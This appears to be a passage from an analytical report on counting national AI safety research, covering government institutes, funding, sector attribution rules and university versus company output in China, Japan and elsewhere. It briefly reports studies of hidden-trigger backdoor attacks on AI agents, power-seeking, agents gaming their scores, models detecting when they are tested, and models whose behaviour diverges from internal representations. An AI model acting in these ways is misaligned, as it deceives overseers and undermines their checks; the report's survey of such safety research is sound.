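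Singapore gave the role of AI safety institute to an existing body, the Digital Trust Centre at Nanyang Technological University, which works with the government's media and communications authority, according to Singapore AISI's *About Us*. Digital Trust Centre's *About us* lists "content assurance" among the institute's research areas. A $50 million grant, which began in October 2022, before the center became the safety institute, also covers the center's other work on digital trust. Araujo and colleagues give the institute's setup funding as $37 million, which is almost certainly the same grant in US dollars, so adding the two figures would count the money twice.

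Nanyang Technological University has 75 top-cited safety articles, compared with 165 for Singapore as a whole. The Singapore AI Safety Hub, an independent group, needs its own entry in a list of organizations, but any papers by people who also work at a university should count only once. The government's plan to spend more than S$1 billion on public AI research by 2030 is much too broad to include. The Nation's *Singapore to put more than US$779 million into public AI research* (2026) mentions "responsible AI" as only one of the plan's priorities.

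India's institute connects universities, startups, companies and government bodies in what New India Samachar (2026), a government magazine, calls a hub-and-spoke model. As with China's CnAISDA, a compiler has to avoid crediting the hub with work its members would have done anyway. A compiler could look for papers from the Centre for Responsible AI at the Indian Institute of Technology Madras, which again uses a different term for the subject, "responsible AI" rather than "AI safety".

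The wider IndiaAI Mission has a budget of ₹1,000 crore (10 billion rupees) for 2026–27, according to Takshashila's *India AI Mission* (2026). The government had budgeted ₹2,000 crore for the previous year, then cut the estimate to ₹800 crore. Most of this money is not for safety, and over 85% of the computing subsidies the mission has paid out went toward developing Indian generative models.

Indian officials also mean something different by safety. In a foreword to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, the minister Ashwini Vaishnaw ties it to inclusion and institutional readiness. *For People, Planet, and Progress* (Singh, 2026) describes how the focus of the AI summits moved from existential risk at Bletchley Park in 2023 to the real-world effects of AI in New Delhi in February 2026. Araujo and colleagues had thought a second wave of institutes might take this direction. A count of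 everything these institutes do would include many projects on access and development, and little would remain if the count were limited to frontier safety work.

France created INESIA, its national institute for AI evaluation and security, in early 2025. It is not a separate legal entity, according to Inria's *On the importance of a national AI strategy*. Its members are Inria, the cybersecurity agency ANSSI, the testing laboratory LNE and PEReN, a government center on digital regulation. LeMagIT's *Évaluation des risques de l’IA* (2026) reports that they plan 11 projects for 2026 and 2027, including work on systemic risks and the evaluation of AI agents. A count should treat these projects as plans until results appear.

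The clearest figure for French spending is €13.5 million for an Inria research program on evaluating AI safety and reliability, which LaLIST's *Lancement du programme Évaluation de l’IA* (2026) announced in October. The count should include this money once, under Inria, even if INESIA also describes the program as its own. Testing is harder to count. LNE (2025) reports more than 1,500 evaluations of AI systems, including language, image and robotics software, and has specialized in the field for more than 15 years. Few of these evaluations can have involved frontier models, which hardly existed for most of that time.

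French evaluators may also have trouble getting access to models, which better translation would not solve. Inria's head, Bruno Sportisse, argues that evaluation will remain unrealistic if developers won't share information such as model weights. In Alliancy's *L’Inria doit faire de la recherche de très haut niveau dans l’urgence* (2026), he says French researchers need their own test suites so that developers find it worthwhile to talk to them.

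German government work on AI safety is much harder to find than German papers. Germany had no institute on the 2024 list, and ActuIA's December 2024 review described France as the only EU member state in the international network. On July 17, 2026, French and German officials met in Bonn and agreed to cooperate on evaluating the most advanced models. Alliancy lists the German AI Safety and Security Institute as a participant but notes that the declaration gives no details of projects or money. Until the institute publishes a staff number or a test, a count can record only that it exists.

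The European Union's AI Office needs a separate entry because it is both a regulator and an evaluator. Araujo and colleagues put its setup funding at €46.5 million. Its staff should not go into the French or German totals, and people who enforce the EU's AI law should not count as researchers.

In December 2025 the international network dropped "safety" from its name and became the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. According to J-AISI (2026), its ten members in July 2026 included Japan, South Korea, Singapore, France and the EU, but not Germany or India. India had hosted a meeting of the network that February. Using membership to decide whether a country has a safety institute would therefore leave out two of the six countries.

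### What a regular report adds

Japan comes closest to having a regular report like Concordia AI's. J-AISI's *National Status Report on AI Safety in Japan 2025* (2026) is part of an annual series, but despite its English title it covers mainly the institute's own activities. The Japanese title, *AI セーフティ年次レポート 2025*, means only "AI Safety Annual Report 2025". A companion volume, *Factsheet of AI Safety in Japan 2025* (2026), covers laws, guidelines and public bodies. Neither volume lists the country's safety papers or university groups. France's roadmap and Singapore's web pages also describe what their institutes do or plan to do.

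Without a list of papers, a country's government is mostly what outsiders see. Someone who wants to know about Chinese research can browse hundreds of papers and find the professors who supervised them. For Japan, the same person would find an institute, several guides and a row in ETO's table that ends in 2024. They might conclude that Japanese universities do little, but nobody has gathered the papers that would show whether this is true. Specialists have spent years looking for Chinese papers, which also distorts comparisons with other countries.

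### Japan from papers to institute

Japan's official documents are detailed enough to illustrate the whole procedure. The compiler first has to choose a definition of AI safety, because J-AISI's is too broad for this count. It includes fairness, privacy, transparency and the security of AI systems, some of which ETO and Concordia AI leave out.

The estimate for papers starts with ETO's 931 articles from Japan. If output grew at a steady rate, about 225 of them date from 2024, or 19 a month. In China that year, Concordia AI's count of frontier papers was about a tenth of ETO's broader count. If the same ratio held in Japan, researchers there published about two frontier safety papers a month. The ratio could easily be different, so the compiler should check it using ETO's labels for safety and large language models.

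The next step is to search in Japanese. Useful terms include AIセーフティ, which borrows the English word "safety", and AI安全性, which uses the ordinary Japanese word. The 2025 conference of the Japanese Society for Artificial Intelligence had a session on safety measures for large-scale models, which J-AISI helped organize. Checking each talk against ETO's data would show how much an English-language count misses. The compiler should also search the publications of J-AISI's research partners, RIKEN, the National Institute of Informatics, AIST and NICT. J-AISI published an account of their safety work in September 2025.

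J-AISI itself would add little to the paper count. Its status report lists a June 2025 guide to known attacks on AI systems, which is already online, and another paper due in March 2026. The guide probably qualifies under ETO's definition. Whether it qualifies under Concordia AI's rules would depend on how much of it concerns frontier models.

Most of the institute's work belongs in an inventory by function.

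| Function | Main entries | How to count them |
|---|---|---|
| Research | Paper on known attacks (June 2025), report on AI's effects on society (October 2025) | Count the paper here or with the other papers, not both |
| Testing | Open-source evaluation tool (September 2025), joint exercises with other institutes (reports in July 2025) | One tool, plus a share of each exercise |
| Standards and guidance | Revised guides to evaluation and adversarial testing (March 2025), data-quality guidebook (December 2025) | One entry for each guide, with its editions |
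| Representing Japan abroad | Cooperation agreement with Anthropic (October 2025), Hiroshima forum (January 2026) | Keep out of research totals |

Singapore's institute also published reports on the joint exercises, so adding the two countries' test rounds together would count those exercises twice. The status report is for the fiscal year from April 2025 to March 2026 but includes documents from the two months before that year, so a compiler should use each document's own date.

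The entries for testing reflect less work than they appear to. J-AISI has released a tool that companies can use, but it still lists developing its own ability to evaluate models as a future aim. The tool can be valuable even if J-AISI tests nothing itself. To measure its effect, someone would have to find out how many developers have used it and what they changed as a result.

J-AISI had about 30 staff in March 2026, including part-time workers. Its report lists about 200 staff for Britain's institute and about 60 each for the American one and the EU AI Office. The Japanese figure is a poor estimate of research effort, because some of the staff coordinate ministries, write guidance or attend standards meetings. If ten of the 30 worked half-time, the institute would have 25 full-time equivalents. If two-fifths of their time went to research and testing, that work would have ten full-time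 equivalents. But the count of 30 excludes safety researchers at the partner institutes, who may well outnumber J-AISI's own.

Company work needs a separate search. By March 2026, 25 organizations, nine of them Japanese companies, had answered a questionnaire about how they follow the G7's voluntary code for advanced AI. The answers are public on the OECD's website, so whoever compiles the count could check each Japanese company's answers for specific tests instead of counting each reply as a safety program.

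The Japanese government decided in December 2025 to expand J-AISI immediately to about twice its size. The institute reports that a shortage of AI specialists and limits on civil-service pay make recruitment difficult, so the new posts may take a while to fill. The status report describes six teams and an organization chart from July 2026 shows three, so a count of teams would have halved in four months even if no one had left.

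## Comparing how sectors divide the work

In Japan, the most visible AI safety work comes from a government institute. In China, most of the published research comes from universities, according to the view Labenz formed on his 2026 trip and described on The Cognitive Revolution. He said that companies do some of the research and that China has nothing like the American nonprofits from which the Western field grew. ChinaTalk gives a similar account and describes standards and testing as work for state bodies. In the United States, companies and donor-funded nonprofits supposedly do much more of the work.

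These claims are about the sectors that do or fund the research, namely companies, universities, nonprofits and governments. Testing them requires a rule for crediting papers to sectors, and the obvious rules work badly in China.

### Who counts as what

Papers are usually assigned to sectors by the employers their authors list. The first difficulty is classifying state-backed laboratories such as Shanghai AI Lab, which produces about a tenth of the papers in Concordia AI's database. Sorting by ownership would put these laboratories under government, along with most Chinese universities, which also belong to the state. Sorting by legal form might put some state-backed institutes under nonprofits. China would then seem to have a sizable nonprofit sector, even though these institutes lack the freedom to pursue a subject before the government cares about it, which is what makes nonprofits interesting.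 State-backed laboratories are better given their own category, which readers can merge with another if they wish.

Some people belong to two sectors. Zhou Bowen, for example, directs Shanghai AI Lab and also has a university faculty page. A professor who runs a company may list only the university on a paper, even if the company supplied the computing power. A compiler can't see the company's role from the paper and shouldn't guess at it, but can record every employer an author lists.

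Joint papers are common. *The State of AI Safety in China* describes a study by Peking University and Tencent's WeChat AI, which found that attacks using hidden triggers worked well on AI agents that shop online or use software tools. A Tsinghua University group worked with the company RealAI on image attacks, and Microsoft Research Asia worked with the University of Science and Technology of China on the misuse of AI in chemistry. *AI Safety in China #26* includes more recent collaborations between Tsinghua and Ant Group, and between the government think tank CAICT and two universities.

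Microsoft Research Asia is part of a company, whichever country its research is counted under. But counting it among Chinese companies makes them look more active than they are. Recording the home country of each lab's owner avoids this.

A few organizations do work that a different sector does elsewhere. Concordia AI is a social enterprise that earns consulting fees, so it could count as a company or a nonprofit. Tsinghua's new AI safety hub is part of a university, but its founders modeled it on independent organizations in Berkeley and London. CnAISDA, China's counterpart to foreign AI safety institutes, combines universities and state bodies. Singer and colleagues point out that this structure spared the government from having to choose one of them over the others. A count of research should assign each CnAISDA member's work to that member's own sector.

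### One paper, six rules

A hypothetical paper has six authors. The first three are doctoral students at a university, the fourth is an engineer at a company, and the fifth works at a state-backed laboratory. The last is a professor who lists both the university and a company she runs, and the compiler splits her credit equally between them.

| Rule | University | Company | State-backed laboratory |
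|---|---|---|---|
| Full credit to every sector involved | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Equal credit to every sector involved | 33% | 33% | 33% |
| Credit divided among authors | 58% | 25% | 17% |
| First author only | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| Last author only | 50% | 50% | 0% |
| Last three authors | 17% | 50% | 33% |

The university's share ranges from 17% to 100%. A first-author rule favors universities because students usually do the most work on a paper and are listed first. A rule based on the last three authors gives more credit to senior coauthors from outside the university.

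Counting rules still give different results in a larger set. Suppose that out of 100 papers, 60 come from universities alone, 10 from companies alone and 30 from both. Companies contributed to 40% of the papers, but if a university student is first author on every joint paper, counting by first author credits companies with only 10%. Dividing credit among authors comes closest to measuring who did the work, and it helps to report the number of joint papers as well.

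### Where the Chinese groups are

*The State of AI Safety in China* listed 11 key research groups, at least seven of them at universities. Tsinghua, Peking University and Shanghai Jiao Tong University had two each, and Fudan University had one. The list also included Shanghai AI Lab and two company groups, at ByteDance and Microsoft Research Asia.

Of those two, Microsoft is American, and ByteDance's safety researchers were in the United States. In May 2024, the list therefore gave very little evidence that Chinese companies were publishing much frontier safety research from inside China.

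By 2026 Concordia AI counted 28 groups, 20 of them at universities, according to EconoTimes. The number of groups had more than doubled since 2024, but the universities' share had hardly changed, at 71% compared with 64% to 73%, depending on the sector of the one 2024 group not listed above. The other eight groups presumably include Shanghai AI Lab and several companies, so companies may well have a larger presence than in 2024, but without a breakdown of the eight, it is unclear how much larger.

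Universities make up 71% of the groups but may write more or less than 71% of the papers, because some groups publish more than others. Shanghai AI Lab accounts for about 10% of the papers, yet it would be only one of the 28 groups, or under 4%, if Concordia AI still lists it as a single group. Dividing the credit for each paper in the public database among its authors' employers would give the universities' share of papers.

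### What the American and British figures can show

Nobody seems to have published an equivalent breakdown for the United States or Britain. The nearest thing is ETO's ranking of organizations by number of safety articles, covering 2018 to 2023. Google came first, followed by Carnegie Mellon and Stanford. Tsinghua was fifth, and the rest of the top ten were American. In a second ranking, limited to highly cited articles, Carnegie Mellon was first, and Oxford and the Chinese Academy of Sciences entered the top ten.

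The rankings support part of the claimed pattern. An American company produced the most articles, and no Chinese company made the top ten. But American universities took second and third place, and ETO attributes the American lead to "schools and companies" without mentioning nonprofits. On this evidence, universities are important in both countries.

The method differs from Concordia AI's in ways that affect the comparison:

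- ETO's broad definition takes in popular academic subjects that Concordia AI mostly leaves out, such as fairness.
- ETO ranks whole organizations, while Concordia AI lists research groups. The seven Chinese university groups named above belong to just four universities, so counting by organization would change a lead of seven to two over companies into four to two.
- ETO's figures end in 2023, before most of the growth in Chinese frontier research.
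- ETO counts articles in academic databases. American nonprofits often publish on their own websites, and much of that work never reaches those databases.

The evidence that American nonprofits are important therefore comes mostly from lists of organizations and staff, such as the September 2025 headcount of about 1,100 full-time equivalents. That headcount covers nonprofits well but misses many academics, while Concordia AI's paper count has the opposite bias. Comparing the two counts would exaggerate the difference between the two countries.

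Labenz noticed that the research presented at the Tsinghua hub's launch carried the logos of organizations whose earlier work had inspired it: Apollo Research, METR, Palisade Research, Redwood Research and Britain's AI Security Institute. The first four are independent research groups, and none of the five is a university. The Chinese researchers chose these names, so the list doesn't depend on whom Labenz knows. It covers only one day of talks, but it suggests that independent Western groups have more influence on frontier safety than ETO's ranking implies.

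Britain fits the American pattern only in part. Apollo Research and the London Initiative for Safe AI are independent, and Oxford publishes widely cited work. But by the Japanese institute's count, the British government also employs about 200 people at its own institute, who do research and run tests themselves. China's government also tests models, mainly through CAICT and the registration system, but leaves most of the research to universities and state-backed laboratories. Comparing China with "the West" would hide the difference between Britain and the United States.

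### Do funding rules explain the missing nonprofits?

China's laws on charities and foreign nonprofits make it hard to fund an independent safety group. If these laws are why such groups are rare, other unconventional causes would probably have few nonprofits too, and people who might have founded nonprofits would probably work instead at universities, state-backed laboratories, or organizations that earn fees.

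Labenz heard of no general ban on nonprofits, but he found that most provide services for widely recognized problems and that donors are just as conventional. ChinaTalk describes the few independent safety organizations as thinly staffed or secretive about their finances. Concordia AI, the best-known organization outside the state and universities, sells advisory services.

The United States, rather than China, may be the unusual country. Labenz points out that an American with an odd idea needs only to convince "one wealthy patron", and a handful of donors paid for much of the early field. Japan, South Korea and Germany don't have China's restrictions. If they also have few safety nonprofits, the lack of a committed donor would be a better explanation than Chinese law. Searching for independent groups in those three countries would take little effort and test the theory better than more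 interviews in Beijing.

Funding rules also do not cover companies. ByteDance and Alibaba can pay for safety research from their own revenue, and no charity law stops them from publishing it.

### Is setting standards the government's job?

Labenz has a different explanation for the companies. The Chinese developers that promised safety frameworks under the Seoul commitments hadn't published any, and he guesses this is because companies and officials regard standards as the government's responsibility. The companies talk to the Cyberspace Administration of China weekly, and sometimes daily, so publishing a framework themselves might seem like overstepping.

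If he is right, companies should take part readily in official efforts but publish few standards of their own. They do take part. The 17 that signed safety commitments in December 2024 did so through an industry alliance that AI Frontiers describes as part of CAICT, and IAPS thinks the alliance gives CAICT considerable influence over companies. In April 2026, according to Concordia AI, ten government bodies ordered companies, universities and research institutes to set up committees to review the ethics of AI projects. A framework for frontier risks came from the state-backed Shanghai AI Lab, working with Concordia AI.

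Companies also differ in how they approach safety, although the theory predicts that they should behave much alike because they all deal with the same regulator. According to the notes for Labenz's episode, five of ten companies publish safety evaluations, and he found the big established firms more inclined to do safety work than the start-ups. He suggests several reasons, none of which depends on a belief about whose job it is to set standards. One is that large firms have more to lose and more money to spend. Start-ups may also think that a model behind the frontier adds little danger, because an American company released something equally capable months earlier. He says Meta seemed to reason the same way about its open models.

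The three Chinese companies in the Seoul commitments promised frameworks in 2024 and 2025, so they evidently didn't consider such frameworks improper then. Chinese companies have also helped write standards outside their government's own system. In 2024, Baidu, iFLYTEK, Ant Group and Tencent joined American companies in drafting or reviewing two international standards.

The Chinese companies may simply be late to publish frontier safety frameworks, a practice that was still fairly new even outside China. The second update to the *International AI Safety Report* (2025) found that the number of companies with such frameworks more than doubled in 2025, to at least 12.

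An official request would help separate these explanations. If a regulator asked companies for public frameworks and they produced them within a few months, deference would look like the main reason for the delay. If they lobbied against the request, cost or secrecy would be more likely explanations. The government's own framework sets no duties based on capability, so if companies are leaving frontier risk to the government, nobody is currently responsible for part of that work.

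### How much company work do paper counts hide?

The last explanation is that Chinese companies do a lot of safety work that they don't publish as papers. If so, their share should be larger in counts of tests, staff or technical reports than in counts of papers.

Some of this work is visible, such as the alignment measures, red teaming (deliberate attempts to make a model misbehave) and content-screening tools described in an Alibaba report that AI Safety in China covered. A search for safety papers could miss other work, such as the Qwen team's paper on rewarding coding agents and DeepSeek's measures against agents that game their scores. In 2024 *The State of AI Safety in China* called companies' internal practices "largely a black box", and Colville found in October 2026 that many Chinese laboratories still withheld details of their tests.

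Nobody can measure companies' unpublished safety research directly, but we can calculate how much there would have to be for companies to match universities. The middle estimate for frontier safety research in China, based on papers, was 420 full-time equivalents. If universities account for 70% of these and companies for 15%, that is 294 and 63 people. To match the universities, companies would need another 231 researchers whose work never appeared in a paper, or about 26 at each of the nine developers in SemiAnalysis's review. For comparison, ByteDance was recruiting 10 people for its new safety team. An average of 26 is more than the public evidence supports, but it isn't absurd for companies of this size, especially if it includes engineers who test models before release.

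Counting papers can't explain the whole gap, though. American companies also keep much of their work private, yet ETO found that Google published more safety articles than any other organization in the world. For the counting method to account for all of the gap, Chinese companies would have to publish a much smaller share of their safety work than Google does. Colville's findings make it believable that they publish a smaller share, but don't show how much smaller.

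Funding rules seem the best explanation for the lack of nonprofits, provided that countries with looser rules turn out to have more nonprofits. Paper counts probably exaggerate the universities' lead over companies, but the lead itself is probably real. Labenz's guess may explain why some frameworks are missing, but it doesn't explain who writes the papers. The contrast between large firms and start-ups is evidence against his guess even for the frameworks.

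### Topics without a customer

Some safety research helps to sell a product. A company that offers shopping agents has an obvious reason to study attacks on them. It has less reason to study whether a model seeks power, or how people could supervise a system more capable than themselves. If nonprofits do most of the research on such topics in the United States, these topics might be neglected in China.

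The examples in *The State of AI Safety in China* suggest that universities study at least some safety topics further from products. Tianjin University's benchmark for power-seeking also tested for "reward myopia", a preference for immediate rewards. Yang Yaodong at Peking University wrote about "weak-to-strong correction", an early attempt at supervising stronger models with weaker ones. The company papers were mostly closer to products. ByteDance worked on watermarks and on removing knowledge from models, RealAI on image attacks, and WeChat AI on agents. The clearest exception was the chemistry study, which involved Microsoft. Concordia AI selected these papers as highlights, so they can't show how often each sector chooses such topics.

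Shanghai AI Lab does this kind of work too, including the paper on models that behave well but whose internal representations don't match their behavior. AI Safety in China has also reported Chinese research on self-replicating agents and on safer protein models, neither of which has an obvious buyer.

In the United States and Britain, both nonprofits and companies work on these topics. Labenz named Western counterparts for five Chinese works. Two came from independent groups, Palisade Research and Apollo Research. Two came from Anthropic, one on whether models detect when they are being tested and one, with the company AE Studio, on confining dangerous knowledge. The fifth was a research agenda on AI with guaranteed safety. The method for confining knowledge might have a commercial use, since a developer could sell different customers access to different abilities. Even so, Anthropic, a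 leading American company, publishes on subjects that Chinese companies mostly leave to others.

University incentives help safety research in some ways. Professors with permanent posts don't need donors or customers, and journals and conferences reward new results. Labenz thinks Chinese academics took up safety faster than American ones. ETO's figures don't support this for safety in the broad sense, which still makes up a larger share of AI research in the US than in China. He may be right about frontier safety, for which there is no comparable American count.

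Grants and careers also steer academics toward certain subjects. In 2024 the National Natural Science Foundation of China invited applications for its first projects on value alignment. One call offered 3 million yuan and included safety in two of its six research directions. Another offered 20 million yuan and included safety in one of 11. If the foundation divided each sum evenly among the directions, about 2.8 million yuan, or $390,000, would go to safety. The topics included alignment strategies, automated evaluation, data poisoning and adversarial attacks, which resemble the most common subjects in Concordia AI's database. They didn't include loss of control. AI Safety in China reports that CAICT later ranked loss of control as a medium-to-low priority, which suggests that other state bodies may not rush to fund it either.

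Labenz found Chinese safety research less speculative than American work and more concerned with reliability and protecting minors. He attributes this partly to the researchers, since professors have usually advanced one academic step at a time and don't want to seem strange. ChinaTalk similarly describes state-centered research as more hierarchical and more dependent on credentials. A Chinese doctoral student has to publish and graduate, whereas a young American can leave college, join a small nonprofit and spend years on an idea that neither the government nor a large company values.

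Universities can probably replace nonprofits in developing a topic that already has a name, a method and some published results. They may be slower to start a new topic. The paper R²AI, from Shanghai AI Lab's director and his colleagues, appeared 16 months after the Western agenda on guaranteed safety that it cites. But the Chinese talk on switching off hazardous parts of a model took place in July 2026, the same month that the similar paper by AE Studio and Anthropic appeared. An earlier Western paper on the underlying technique had come out about 21 months before the talk. Labenz thinks the Chinese group arrived at the idea independently.

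Comparing more than these two cases could settle the matter. Someone could list 30 safety topics that had no commercial use when they first appeared, then record the date and sector of the first paper on each one worldwide and the first from China. If Chinese universities usually came a year or two after a foreign nonprofit, China would be relying on other countries' donors to open new subjects. If Chinese universities were often first, the lack of nonprofits would matter less than ChinaTalk fears.

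The Tsinghua hub could do some of what an American nonprofit does while remaining part of a university, if it gives residencies to people who have no academic post and no paper due.
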